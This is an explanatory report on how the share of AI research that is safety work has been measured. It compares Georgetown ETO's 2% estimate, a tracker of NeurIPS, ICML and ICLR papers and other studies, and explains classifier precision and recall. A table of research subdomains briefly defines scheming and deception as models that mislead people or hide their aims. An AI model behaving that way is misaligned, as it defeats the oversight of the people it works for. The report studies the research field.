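# What share of AI research is safety work, and how that share has been measured

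## What has to be decided before safety research can be counted

AI safety research aims to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, whether through malfunction, misuse or the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. Several groups have tried to measure its share of AI research, with very different results. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, puts safety at about 2% of research articles on AI. Safety made up 8.3% of the papers that two leading machine-learning conferences accepted in 2026. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 16% of five large companies' papers on generative AI (systems that produce text or images).

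All three figures can be accurate because they measure different things. ETO searched scholarly articles of every kind from 2018 to 2023 and used a broad definition of safety. The conference figure is based on a much narrower definition, a later year and a more selective set of papers. Strauss and colleagues also used a broad definition, but left out the companies' research on other branches of AI.

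### The safety share

Each of these figures is a *safety share*, a fraction with the safety publications in some set on top and all the publications in that set underneath:

safety share = safety publications ÷ all publications in the same set

Anyone who computes the share of AI research that is safety work has to decide what counts as safety, which body of publications (the *corpus*) to search, what total to divide by, and how to label each paper. Choosing the corpus does not determine the total. Strauss and colleagues drew most of their papers from OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly work, but kept only those with a term such as "language model" or "GPT" in the title or abstract. Google and Microsoft also publish a great deal on other subjects, so dividing the same number of safety papers by all their papers would have given a smaller share.

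Counting only safety papers would avoid having to decide on a total, but the count would be hard to interpret. The number of AI conference papers has grown almost exponentially over the past decade, according to *Position* (2025), a critique of the conference system. In a field growing that fast, the number of safety papers can rise every year while their share falls.

### Safety, ethics, reliability and capabilities

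ETO found no widely accepted standard for what belongs in AI safety, so it wrote its own. Much of the difficulty is in separating safety from three neighbouring kinds of work. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, chose 88 journal papers to present at its December meeting, and the list includes a fairly clear example of each.

*VLMGuard* is a safety paper because it aims to stop people from misusing a capable system. It describes a way to build detectors for malicious prompts sent to models that read both images and text. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* belongs to AI ethics, the study of harms that AI systems do to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Demographic parity requires a model's predictions to have the same distribution in every group, such as men and women, and "unawareness"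 means that the model cannot use group membership when it predicts.

*ASAT* is about reliability, specifically how a system can recognise an input unlike anything in its training data. This matters as much for a medical scanner as for a chatbot. *AdaCubic* presents a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's internal numbers during training. That is capabilities research, which is meant to make AI systems more able, faster or cheaper.

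How many of these four papers are about safety depends on how safety is defined. ETO's definition includes robustness to unfamiliar inputs, unwanted bias and the implementation of specific fairness rules, but excludes general improvements such as a new training algorithm. Three of the four papers would probably count under it. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), a study of ten conferences, limited safety to work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Only *VLMGuard* fits this narrower definition, often called *frontier safety*. The safety share is therefore probably 75% under the first definition and 25% under the second, although nobody disagrees about what the papers contain. Silva and Oduro call their definitions "our main design decision", and the same would be true of every measurement of this kind.

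Papers often don't fit neatly into one category. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, can make it both safer and more useful. Silva and Oduro gave each paper a single label based on its main focus, which keeps the categories from overlapping but doesn't show which papers serve both purposes.

A safety share of 8% also does not mean that the other 92% is capabilities research. The NeurIPS list, for example, includes a statistical test for whether random objects are independent of one another, which is not really an attempt to make AI more powerful.

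### Where AI research appears

Computer scientists publish first at selective conferences and only sometimes write a journal version, whereas researchers in most sciences publish in journals. *Viewpoint* (2011) contrasts this custom with that of all other disciplines. The three leading general conferences in machine learning are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Authors submit complete papers by a yearly deadline, several reviewers score each one, and the organisers accept roughly a quarter. NeurIPS received 21,575 valid submissions to its main track in 2025 and accepted 5,290, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

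Submissions to AI conferences keep rising. *Rejoinder* (2026), a paper on peer review, reports that ICML received 26,600 valid submissions in 2026. Submissions to ICLR 2027 look likely to exceed 60,000, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), even though ICLR now limits each author to 20. Such limits also affect the measured share of safety research, because they change which papers are in the corpus and how many there are in total.

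Speed is a large part of the appeal of conferences. *An alignment journal features and policies*, a plan for a new journal, lists their practical advantages: a fixed deadline pushes authors and reviewers to work quickly, and the organisers can draw reviewers from the people submitting. But a rejected paper may wait months for the next deadline, so many researchers post a *preprint*, a manuscript made public without peer review, usually on the arXiv server. *Everyone Else Does It* (2025) cites an estimate that about 77% of computer-science preprints on arXiv eventually reached a peer-reviewed venue. A corpus that combines preprints with conference papers will therefore contain many works twice unless someone merges the copies.

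Conferences also host workshops, smaller meetings on a single theme with lighter review, where researchers often show early results. Most conference counts miss these papers because they include only the main track. Journals also publish research, and they accept papers all year. In 2026 the Alignment Journal, a journal for research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, began inviting submissions. It will not cover all safety research, because its editors want theory and general principles, according to *the alignment journal organization personnel and scope*. They expect to reject papers that only introduce a benchmark (a standard test for models), and for now are unlikely to review work on ethics or governance.

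Different venues attract different kinds of safety work. At the ten conferences that Silva and Oduro searched, 72% of safety papers dealt with one of three topics: interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to expose its weaknesses) and alignment training. The seven conferences on machine learning and language processing published 97.1% of the safety papers and about the same proportion of all papers in the study. By contrast, about a third of ethics papers appeared at three specialised conferences that published only 2.5% of all papers.

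Companies publish some of their research only on their own websites. OpenAlex held no papers from Anthropic, a leading AI company, so Strauss and colleagues collected them from the company's site. They excluded system cards, which describe a new model and the tests the company ran on it, although these documents often report safety evaluations at length. Websites also differ in what they list. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, an analysis of three companies, warns that an entry in a paper index is not equivalent to a blog post on a front page.

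Finally, people post conceptual arguments and early findings on research forums such as the Alignment Forum. Posts are published immediately. Experts scrutinize a few closely, but most receive little feedback. Because so much safety work appears in workshops, preprints, company reports and forums, a count of conference papers is better evidence of how far safety has entered mainstream machine learning than of how much safety research exists.

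### Labelling the papers

Silva and Oduro's corpus held 69,290 papers, far too many for two people to read. Searching for keywords takes the least effort, but it can pick up unrelated papers, because "alignment" can refer to lining up two images and "bias" is a technical term in statistics. Recent studies mostly use a *classifier*, a program that labels each paper as safety work or not, guided by a written definition with rules for applying it (a *rubric*). ETO's staff labelled a sample of articles by hand and used it to develop a classifier for the rest. Silva and Oduro gave a language model their definitions and each paper's title and abstract.

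Two numbers describe how well a classifier does. Suppose a set contains ten papers, of which four are safety papers under the rubric. The classifier labels five papers as safety, and three of those labels are correct. Its *precision*, the fraction of its safety labels that are correct, is 3/5, or 60%. Its *recall*, the fraction of the true safety papers that it finds, is 3/4, or 75%. The measured safety share is 50%, while the true one is 40%. The quantities are linked by a simple rule:

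measured share = true share × recall ÷ precision

Here that gives 40% × 0.75 ÷ 0.60 = 50%. The two kinds of error can also cancel. If the classifier had labelled four papers as safety and got three right, precision and recall would both be 75% and the measured share would be exactly 40%, even though it missed one safety paper and wrongly included one other paper. A correct total is therefore weak evidence that the individual labels are correct.

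Wrongly counting papers as safety work distorts the measured share most when safety papers are rare. If 20 of 1,000 papers are safety papers, the true share is 2%. A classifier that finds all 20 but also mislabels 20 of the other 980 as safety would double the measured share to 4%. It would still have labelled 98% of the papers correctly, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of a safety count.

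Researchers can reduce false hits at the risk of missing more relevant papers, or the reverse. ETO built its classifier from many simple labelling rules and kept only those with a precision of at least 74%, so up to 26% of the papers a rule picked out could be false hits. Silva and Oduro's first screen favoured recall and kept any paper it was unsure about, because a paper dropped at that point would not be considered again. A second pass, with longer instructions and worked examples, then removed false hits. Precision and recall are both measured against the rubric, so a classifier with perfect scores under a broad definition would still give the wrong answer to someone who wanted to know about frontier safety.

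### Publications and effort

A safety share describes what researchers publish. An *effort share* is the fraction of an organisation's research staff, money or computing that goes to safety, whether or not anything is published. It also depends on the total used as the denominator. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a hypothetical AI company that uses 50% of its computing for capabilities research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. These figures are assumptions, not survey data. Safety receives 5% of the company's total computing but about 9% of its research computing.

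Funders want to know whether a field is neglected, and a publication share helps because it covers thousands of organisations that would never disclose their spending. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues cited an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications were on safety as a sign that far more resources were going into making AI powerful than into making it safe. The inference is reasonable but loose, because a short theoretical paper and a project that used thousands of chips for months each count as one publication.

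Policymakers who want to change what companies do need the effort share, because it is far more sensible to set a minimum for computing or spending than for papers. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project suggested that the US government require companies to devote a minimum fraction of their computing, such as 25%, to safety research. It expected regulators to find it very hard to tell safety research from capabilities research, since most projects would probably mix the two. It therefore proposed making companies publish the code and results from that computing, with limited exceptions, so that any capabilities research labeled as safety would also help their competitors.

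Outside evaluators want to compare what a company's leaders say with what its researchers do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, includes technical safety research among its 37 indicators. Its reviewers found that public reassurance from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from those companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. Published research is attractive evidence for such a comparison because anyone can count it, but companies choose what to publish. If a company had 100 research projects of equal size, ten of them on safety, and published everything, its safety share and its effort share would both be 10%. If it then kept 60 of the other projects secret to protect its commercial lead, it would publish ten safety papers out of 40, and its safety share would rise to 25% while its effort share stayed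 at 10%.

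## All scholarly articles on AI: Georgetown's estimate of 2 percent

ETO has made the broadest estimate of the safety share so far. It is part of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown research centre that published an earlier, rougher estimate in 2022.

### The 2022 estimate from citations

Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, looked for safety research using CSET's Map of Science, which groups articles into clusters by how they cite one another. A cluster can include relevant articles that a keyword search would miss because they use different terms.

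The Georgetown researchers looked for work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system works out its goal from people's behaviour or feedback. They began with 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained one of their keywords and at least half were about AI. They read some titles from each cluster and kept 13. They then read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each of those and dropped any cluster where less than 40% of the sample seemed relevant, which left eight.

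Those eight clusters held 15,197 papers. All the clusters made up mostly of AI papers held more than 1.9 million, so safety made up about 0.8%, which Toner and Acharya reported as "less than 1 percent". The estimate could be too high or too low. Some papers in the eight clusters had nothing to do with safety, and weighting each cluster by its estimated relevance would cut the count to about 12,500. But the method also misses any safety paper in a cluster about something else. It favours subjects whose authors cite one another heavily. The largest cluster, with 29% of the papers, was almost entirely about adversarial examples, inputs altered to make a model fail.

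### The corpus and the total

ETO instead decides whether each article is about safety. It starts with the Merged Academic Corpus, a database of more than 280 million scholarly articles on all subjects. ETO's *Documentation* for the corpus lists five sources, including arXiv and OpenAlex. ETO merges records that match closely enough, for example in title and authors' surnames, so a preprint and its later conference version should usually count as one article.

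To find the articles on AI, ETO trained models on arXiv papers, which carry subject tags from their authors and arXiv's editors. It then ran the models on every article since 2010 with an English title or abstract. About half of the corpus has no abstract, so the models classified some articles by title alone. Articles published only in Chinese are missing, as is any work that companies or armed forces have not published.

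The models identify AI articles in every discipline, so the total includes much applied work. *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, a post about the website where ETO publishes its figures, reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine from 2019 to 2024, roughly 10% of all AI research. Over the same years, the State Grid Corporation of China, an electricity company, had 1,834 AI articles, more than Meta's 1,746. An article that uses a standard technique to forecast electricity demand adds to the total, but its authors were probably never going to work on AI safety. ETO's safety share is therefore likely lower than the share among researchers who develop AI systems.

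### What counts as safety

Under ETO's definition, safety research tries to ensure that AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" once people use them in the real world. The definition refers to real-world use because a system that does well in a laboratory may face different data or deliberate attacks outside it. Safety also has to be the article's main subject, so a short impact assessment at the end of an article about something else isn't enough.

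ETO's guidance draws some fairly fine distinctions:

| Subject | Usually counts | Usually does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Making a system follow a specific definition of fairness | Arguing about what fairness should mean |
| Moral values | Methods for making a system follow utilitarian values | Arguing that utilitarianism is the best moral theory |
| Performance | Coping with unfamiliar, noisy or malicious inputs | Making systems more accurate or efficient in general |
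| Data | Unwanted bias in training data | Most work on preserving privacy |
| Governance | Measures that affect a system in use, such as training its users | Most research on public policy |
| Security | Monitoring and controlling AI systems | Using AI to prevent crime or detect intruders |

The definition also includes explainability (ways of showing why a system produced a particular result) and work on aligning AI systems with human intentions. Among the research it covers, ETO picked out prominent clusters in 2024 whose themes included data poisoning (corrupting a model's training data), algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Much of this would fall outside frontier safety, so the frontier safety share of the same corpus must be smaller, perhaps much smaller.

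In other respects the definition is narrow. It excludes research agendas, and it is less likely to cover articles that mainly define questions for future work. That might rule out *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Toner and Acharya describe as an effort to turn philosophical worries about AI into technical problems that researchers could work on. The definition also excludes studies of safety research, such as ETO's own analysis.

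### From 2,806 articles to all of them

ETO's staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as safety research or not. Other CSET researchers independently marked 256 of the same articles using the same written definition, and they agreed with ETO's staff on 75% of them.

A few thousand examples are not many for training a classifier, so ETO used a technique called *weak supervision*, which replaces most of the hand labelling with simple rules. The process had four steps:

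1. ETO combined the 2,806 annotated articles with 15,000 unlabelled AI articles. It set aside 15% for developing the rules and another 15% for testing the finished classifier, and used the remaining 70% for training.
2. It wrote 83 rules, known as labelling functions. Of these, 69 checked for particular words, text patterns, venues or dates, and 14 relied on groups of articles with similar wording. ETO applied its 74% precision threshold to the rules' results on the development articles.
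3. It applied the rules to the training articles and combined the results into a provisional label for each one. These are "weak" labels because the rules make mistakes and sometimes contradict one another, as they did on about a tenth of the development articles.
4. It trained a classifier on the weak labels, tested it on articles that staff had marked by hand, and ran it on all the English-language AI articles in the corpus.

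In the test, the classifier had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%. CSET's classifiers for other subjects have better precision. *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) reported 80% for cybersecurity, 86% for chip design and manufacturing, and 88% for the development of large language models. Safety research is probably harder to classify because its boundaries are less clear.

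The false hits and missed articles nearly cancel out in ETO's hand-marked test articles, but they may not across the whole corpus. ETO picked its sample partly from conferences and workshops related to safety, and its published scores imply that about 30% of the test articles were safety articles, compared with 2% or 3% of AI articles in general. With safety articles that rare, precision across the whole corpus could be a good deal lower than 73%, and the true safety share could be lower than ETO's estimate.

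### Three sets of results

ETO's first full analysis, *The state of global AI safety research* (2024), counted about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022 and estimated that they made up 2% of AI research. A companion post, *The state of global AI research*, put the total at about 1.2 million articles, which would make the share 2.5%. However, the companion post's figures for robotics and language processing suggest a total closer to 1.23 million, so the share before rounding was probably about 2.4%. Safety articles were cited 33 times on average, compared with 16 for all AI articles.

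Semafor, a news site that saw the analysis before its release, reported that safety made up 5% of the 172,621 AI papers that American authors published from 2017 to 2021, compared with 1% of Chinese papers.

The 2025 update moved the period forward by a year, to 2018 through 2023. ETO now counted about 45,000 safety articles and still put the share at about 2%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the earlier release. For 45,000 articles to round to 2%, the total would have to be at least about 1.8 million AI articles, and replacing 2017 with 2023 could hardly have added 600,000. Either ETO rounded loosely or it had changed how it identified AI articles. The second explanation is plausible, since Aiken and colleagues mention an update to CSET's AI classifier in their December 2024 paper.

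The Almanac now covers 2019 to 2024. Its safety page, ETO's *AI safety*, lists 11,829 articles with at least one American author and gives this as 21% of the world total. The total must therefore be about

11,829 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 56,300 safety articles.

Because 21% is a rounded figure, the real number could be anywhere from 55,000 to 57,700. The same calculation works for AI research as a whole. ETO lists 459,932 AI articles with Chinese authors, or 25% of the total, which implies about 1.84 million altogether. The newest safety share is then

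56,300 ÷ 1,840,000 ≈ 3.1%,

or between 2.9% and 3.2% once rounding is taken into account. So the current data point to about 3%, not 2%.

The same two pages make it possible to work out a safety share for each country:

| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | All AI articles, 2019–2024 | Safety share | Growth in safety articles | Growth in all AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 261,681 | 4.5% | 66% | 35% |
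| Germany | 2,588 | 66,723 | 3.9% | 139% | 43% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 44,181 | 3.4% | 137% | 43% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 77,219 | 3.2% | 119% | 48% |
| China | 6,772 | 459,932 | 1.5% | 365% | 119% |
| India | 2,327 | 186,797 | 1.2% | 1,481% | 212% |

China and India have the lowest shares in the table and produce about a third of the world's AI articles, so they pull the global figure down. Their AI research is also growing fastest. If that continued and every country's safety share stayed the same, the global share would fall. So far it has risen, because safety research has grown faster than AI research as a whole in all six countries.

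China's figure covers only work with an English title or abstract. ETO also warns that its coverage of Chinese journals is incomplete, and it cannot tell whether the missing articles would raise or lower the share.

Large companies' safety shares are well above the global average in the same data. Safety makes up about 9% of IBM's AI articles, 8% of Amazon's and 7% of Microsoft's, compared with 3.4% for Alibaba. This may be partly because companies that build general AI systems publish less of the applied work that adds to the global total.

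The American share of safety articles fell from 40% in the first release to 30% in the second and 21% in the current one. Part of the fall is real, because Chinese and Indian output grew much faster. But in October 2025 ETO also changed its underlying data and the model it uses to match authors to organisations. Differences between releases are therefore a poor guide to trends, and growth rates within a single release are safer to use.

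### How a fast-growing field can stay at 2%

In the first release, safety research grew by 315% between 2017 and 2022. The estimate in the next release was still about 2%, which ETO attributed to AI research as a whole growing too. If a field publishes 20 safety articles out of 1,000 one year and 80 out of 4,000 a few years later, safety research has grown by 300% but its share is still 2%.

That is only part of the explanation, because AI research grew much more slowly than safety research. An increase of 315% means that the number of safety articles per year was multiplied by 4.15. AI articles as a whole grew by 121%, so their number was multiplied by 2.21. The yearly safety share must therefore have risen by a factor of

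4.15 ÷ 2.21 ≈ 1.9.

The safety share of AI research nearly doubled in five years. The 2% figure doesn't show this because ETO adds up six years of articles before dividing. If safety research and AI research as a whole each grew at a steady rate, the safety share would have risen from about 1.6% in 2017 to 3.1% in 2022. The share for all six years combined would have been 2.4%, which rounds to 2%. Moving the period forward by a year changes the result only slightly, since five of the six years stay the same.

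Georgetown's flat 2% figure is thus compatible with a fairly rapid shift toward safety. The shift was much steeper at the ten conferences that Silva and Oduro studied, where safety's share of papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025.

A yearly series would be more informative than pooled figures, and outsiders can produce one with ETO's free OpenAlex overlay. According to ETO's *Documentation*, this dataset marks which works in OpenAlex are AI research and which of those are safety research. ETO warns that its data for the latest two years may be materially incomplete, so figures for those years would need some caution.

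### The figure in public debate

Semafor first reported the estimate in April 2024, presenting the 2% as a sign that AI safety was more talked about than researched. It also reported that CSET had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, a charity whose main backer, Dustin Moskovitz, is a prominent advocate of AI safety. ETO's choice of definition is evidence against a bias toward the low number that such a funder might welcome, because limiting safety to catastrophic risks would have produced a smaller share and a stronger case that the field was neglected.

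The same article included several objections to drawing conclusions from the figure. One was that 30,000 papers is a lot for such a young technology, and the article's author asked how many papers on car safety had appeared before the Model T. This is a fair objection to the word "only", since a share can't show how much research a problem needs. Another objection was that companies would say safety is part of their ordinary work and doesn't always lead to a paper. The article noted that OpenAI was not among the major contributors in ETO's data, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently said that more and more of the company was thinking about safety.

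The number became less accurate as others repeated it. Two days after Semafor's report, DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) said "less than 2%" of AI research focused on safety, but the unrounded figure was probably above 2%. It also listed governance among the topics covered, although ETO's definition leaves out most policy research.

The estimate reached its most prominent audience in May 2024, when *Science* published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, written by a group that included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI. The paper cites two sources for its figure of 1–3%, Toner and Acharya's study and ETO's Almanac. These sources used different methods but came from the same centre at Georgetown and drew on versions of the same corpus, so they are not fully independent. Toner and Acharya's result of 0.8% was slightly below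 the range, while ETO's newest data put the share at the top of it.

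## Papers accepted at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, 2019 to 2026

ETO's total includes much applied research. The AI Safety Research Tracker, released in 2026, better reflects the safety share among people who develop AI, because it covers only papers accepted at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Its developers couldn't find a dataset that gave an overview of safety research, so they built one with a grant from BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* describes the results.

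### How the tracker labels papers

The corpus holds 55,794 papers. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, reads the title and abstract of each one and puts it in one of four classes:

- AI safety, limited to frontier systems and misalignment
- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

Every paper has to go somewhere, so the last class must also contain work such as pure theory.

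The model then assigns each safety paper to one of 17 subdomains and scores how central safety is to the paper on a seven-point scale. Every safety paper counts toward the safety share, whatever its score. Counting only the papers that are mainly about safety would give a lower share, which can be calculated from the developers' published data.

### The yearly shares

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
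|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |
| All years | 2,328 | 55,794 | 4.2% |

The safety share rose about 25-fold between 2019 and 2026. That multiple is sensitive to small errors because the model found only nine safety papers in 2019. If it missed three others that year, the true rise would be about 19-fold. The share grew about 5.5-fold from 2023 to 2026, and that increase is based on much larger numbers of papers.

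The 2026 figure leaves out NeurIPS, the largest of the three conferences. The tracker does not appear to have been updated since its release, and the conference was scheduled for 6 to 13 December (NeurIPS, 2026). *NeurIPS 2026*, a guide to the conference's papers (Sokolov and Kogan, 2026), puts the main track at 7,896 papers. Adding them would bring the year's total to about 19,900, of which the tracker covers roughly 60%.

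The missing papers probably won't change the figure much. If 6.1% of them are about safety, the same as for all three conferences in 2025, the full-year share for 2026 will be 7.4%. If 10% are, it will be 9.0%. The developers found similar shares at all three conferences, so a large change is less likely. But topics can shift within a year. Sokolov and Kogan found that between ICLR in April and NeurIPS in December, the share of abstracts mentioning coding agents more than doubled, while the share mentioning chain-of-thought (reasoning that a model writes out step by step) fell by about 40%.

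### Why the share jumped in 2024

The number of safety papers more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, from 101 to 370, while the total number of accepted papers grew by about a third. If safety papers had grown at the same rate as the total, there would have been about 136 in 2024.

The most likely cause is the arrival of chatbots. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after the deadline for ICLR 2023 and about two months before the one for ICML 2023, so 2024 was the first year in which all three conferences had deadlines after its release. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), a study of these three conferences and two others, reports that fewer than 340 papers a year had "language model" among their keywords before 2022, compared with 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. During 2024, large language models overtook reinforcement learning, in which a system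 learns from rewards, as the most common topic.

This also changed how much research could count as safety under the tracker's definition. Toner and Acharya found that adversarial examples were already a popular subject before 2022, yet the tracker has only 105 safety papers of all kinds from 2020 to 2022, so most of that work must be in another class. A researcher who switched from fooling image classifiers to fooling chatbots may have moved into the safety class while doing much the same kind of work.

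The spread of language models doesn't seem to explain the whole increase, though. Papers with the "language model" keyword roughly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, while the tracker's safety papers grew more than sevenfold. The comparison is rough because the two sets of conferences differ, but if safety papers had also quadrupled, there would have been about 400 in 2025 instead of 744. Silva and Oduro, who found a similar jump in the same year, link it to institutions' growing concern with safety in 2023.

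Reviewers may also have become more receptive to safety papers. The conferences accepted between 20% and 30% of all submissions throughout the period, so a general lowering of standards can't explain the increase. But the tracker has no data on rejected papers, so it can't show whether researchers submitted more safety work or reviewers accepted a larger share of it.

### What the safety papers study

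The descriptions in this table give the usual meaning of each subdomain.

| Subdomain | Usual meaning | Papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Working out what happens inside a model | 657 |
| Alignment training | Training models to behave as people intend | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | Resisting inputs designed to make a model fail | 298 |
| Red-teaming | Attacking models to expose their weaknesses | 286 |
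| Safeguards | Filters and other barriers to misuse | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check | 164 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Testing whether a model could help cause serious harm | 55 |
| Monitoring | Watching models in use for signs of bad behaviour | 53 |
| Multi-agent safety | Risks from AI systems interacting with one another | 45 |
| Scheming and deception | Models that mislead people or hide their aims | 34 |
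| Agent foundations | Mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals | 27 |
| Policy and governance | Rules and institutions for AI | 26 |
| Control | Limiting the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned | 9 |
| Strategy and forecasting | Predicting AI progress and planning for it | 8 |
| Model organisms | Models given a flaw on purpose so that researchers can study it | 5 |
| Biorisk | AI's potential to help people make biological weapons | 3 |
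| AI welfare | Whether AI systems have interests that matter morally | 2 |

The four largest subdomains account for 73% of the safety papers. Some of the dangers discussed most in public debate are the subject of very few. In eight years the three conferences accepted 34 papers mainly about scheming and deception, nine about control and three about biorisk.

These small counts probably understate how much researchers have studied the topics. Each paper has only one subdomain, so a method for detecting lies from a model's internal activity could count as interpretability, and a test of a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses could count as a dangerous-capability evaluation. Several of the topics are also new, and the tracker's developers found almost no papers on scheming, monitoring or dangerous capabilities in the early years.

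The tracker also seems to omit the NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track, where researchers can publish new tests of model behaviour. Its totals for 2020, 2022 and 2023 exactly match the main-track counts of Silva and Oduro, who excluded that track. The omission could be one reason the tracker counts so few papers on dangerous-capability evaluations, although its developers don't list it as a limitation.

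In the tracker's data, adversarial robustness was the largest subdomain from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. The early ranking is uncertain, since Silva and Oduro found that interpretability and closely related work already made up 56% of safety papers in 2020. The tracker has 26 safety papers for that year and their study has 34, so classifying a few borderline papers differently could change which topic comes first.

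### Who is behind the papers

To find out who produced the safety papers, the developers ran a second pass on the full texts. They searched each paper's front matter and acknowledgements for names on their own list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model classified every match as an affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention, and assigned each paper a primary organisation, the one that had presumably led the work.

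A company counts as the primary organisation only if its own authors led the paper. The rule is looser for fellowship programmes. MATS, which pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, can be the primary organisation even if it appears only in the acknowledgements. A paper by a MATS fellow and a mentor from Google DeepMind would probably have MATS as its primary organisation, but a count of all affiliations would also include it under Google DeepMind.

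The choice of rule changes the ranking:

- By primary organisation, MATS leads with 48 papers, followed by Mila, a research institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42.
- By any affiliation, Google DeepMind leads with 107 papers, followed by OpenAI with 74 and Anthropic with 51.

Google DeepMind therefore led about 40% of the safety papers that its researchers helped write. Mila ranks high partly because the classifier sometimes credited it with papers that its members had only co-written or mentored, but didn't do the same for companies.

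Counting primary organisations better shows who starts safety projects, while counting all affiliations better shows how widely a company's researchers contribute. Neither count gives the share of a company's papers that are about safety, because the second pass covered only safety papers. A company with 107 safety papers could have published 500 or 5,000 papers in total at these conferences.

Open Philanthropy is credited in 120 papers, far more than any other philanthropic funder. The Long-Term Future Fund is credited in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8. Open Philanthropy still appears in only about 5% of the safety papers.

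### Growth from outside the safety organisations

About 600 of the roughly 2,300 safety papers with retrievable text had a confirmed link to an organisation or funder on the list. The share fell from five of nine papers in 2019 to 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026.

The developers describe this as a slight decline, which seems too mild. Nine papers are too few for a useful starting point, so the totals give a better comparison. Excluding 2026, about 450 of about 1,350 papers are linked, or a third. The linked fraction in 2026 was about half that.

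Known gaps in the data have little effect on this result. The developers couldn't retrieve 45 of the 999 safety papers from 2026 because their titles had changed between submission and publication. If all 45 had a link, the 2026 figure would still be only 20%. The developers also estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations, and correcting for that would add only a percentage point or two. The list of safety organisations is a bigger concern, because if it omits recently founded ones, some of their papers will be counted as coming from outside.

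Between 2019 and 2026, the number of safety papers with retrievable text rose by 945. Papers linked to a listed body rose from five to 150, and the other 800 additional papers had no such link. About 85% of the growth therefore came from outside what the developers call the dedicated ecosystem. That share would probably be even higher if the list were limited to organisations that work only on safety, since it includes Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which do a great deal of other research.

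The developers infer from this that efforts to help the field should focus on making safety research better, more relevant and more varied, instead of only increasing the number of papers and researchers. Their reasoning is presumably that if universities and companies are already producing more safety papers on their own, paying for additional ones achieves less than it used to.

The data support the premise fairly well, but the conclusion also depends on the topics of the outside papers. The developers acknowledge that some papers in the safety class are only vaguely relevant to realistic risks. They considered scoring papers for relevance to existential risk, but found that language models judged it poorly and that people's judgements sometimes conflicted. If most of the outside growth is in popular topics such as interpretability and jailbreaks, recruiting more researchers could still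 be very valuable in neglected ones. There were nine papers on control in eight years, which suggests a shortage of people as well as of quality.

Growth outside the safety organisations may also depend on them in ways that don't appear in acknowledgements. For example, a university group working on a problem Anthropic first described would count as independent if it had no Anthropic money or staff. The developers suggest studying whether papers from safety organisations and papers from other researchers cite one another, which would help show how separate the two groups are.

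### How far to trust the counts

The developers revised the prompt until they considered the labels fair by their own criteria. They published the prompt and the model's reasoning for each paper, so readers can spot individual mistakes. They give no figures for precision or recall, so readers can't tell how common mistakes are.

A measured share of 8.3% would mean a true share of about 6.5% if the model's precision were 70% and its recall 90%, or about 10.7% if those two numbers were reversed. The estimates for the earliest years are the least reliable. If the model wrongly labelled one in every 300 non-safety papers as safety, it would find nine safety papers in 2019 even if there were none. The same error rate would account for only about 40 of the 999 papers it labelled as safety in 2026, so the recent rise is much more reliable than the starting point.

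Reading 100 randomly chosen papers from those counted as safety would be enough to estimate precision to within about ten percentage points. Recall is harder to estimate because the missed papers are scattered among the other 53,466. If someone read a random 1,000 of those and found ten about safety, that would imply around 535 missed papers in all.

For now, the best outside check is the study by Silva and Oduro, which estimated a safety share of 6.4% for ten conferences in 2025, close to the tracker's 6.1%. This is weaker confirmation than it looks because about 59% of their papers came from the same three conferences, and they also used DeepSeek models, which may well make the same mistakes.

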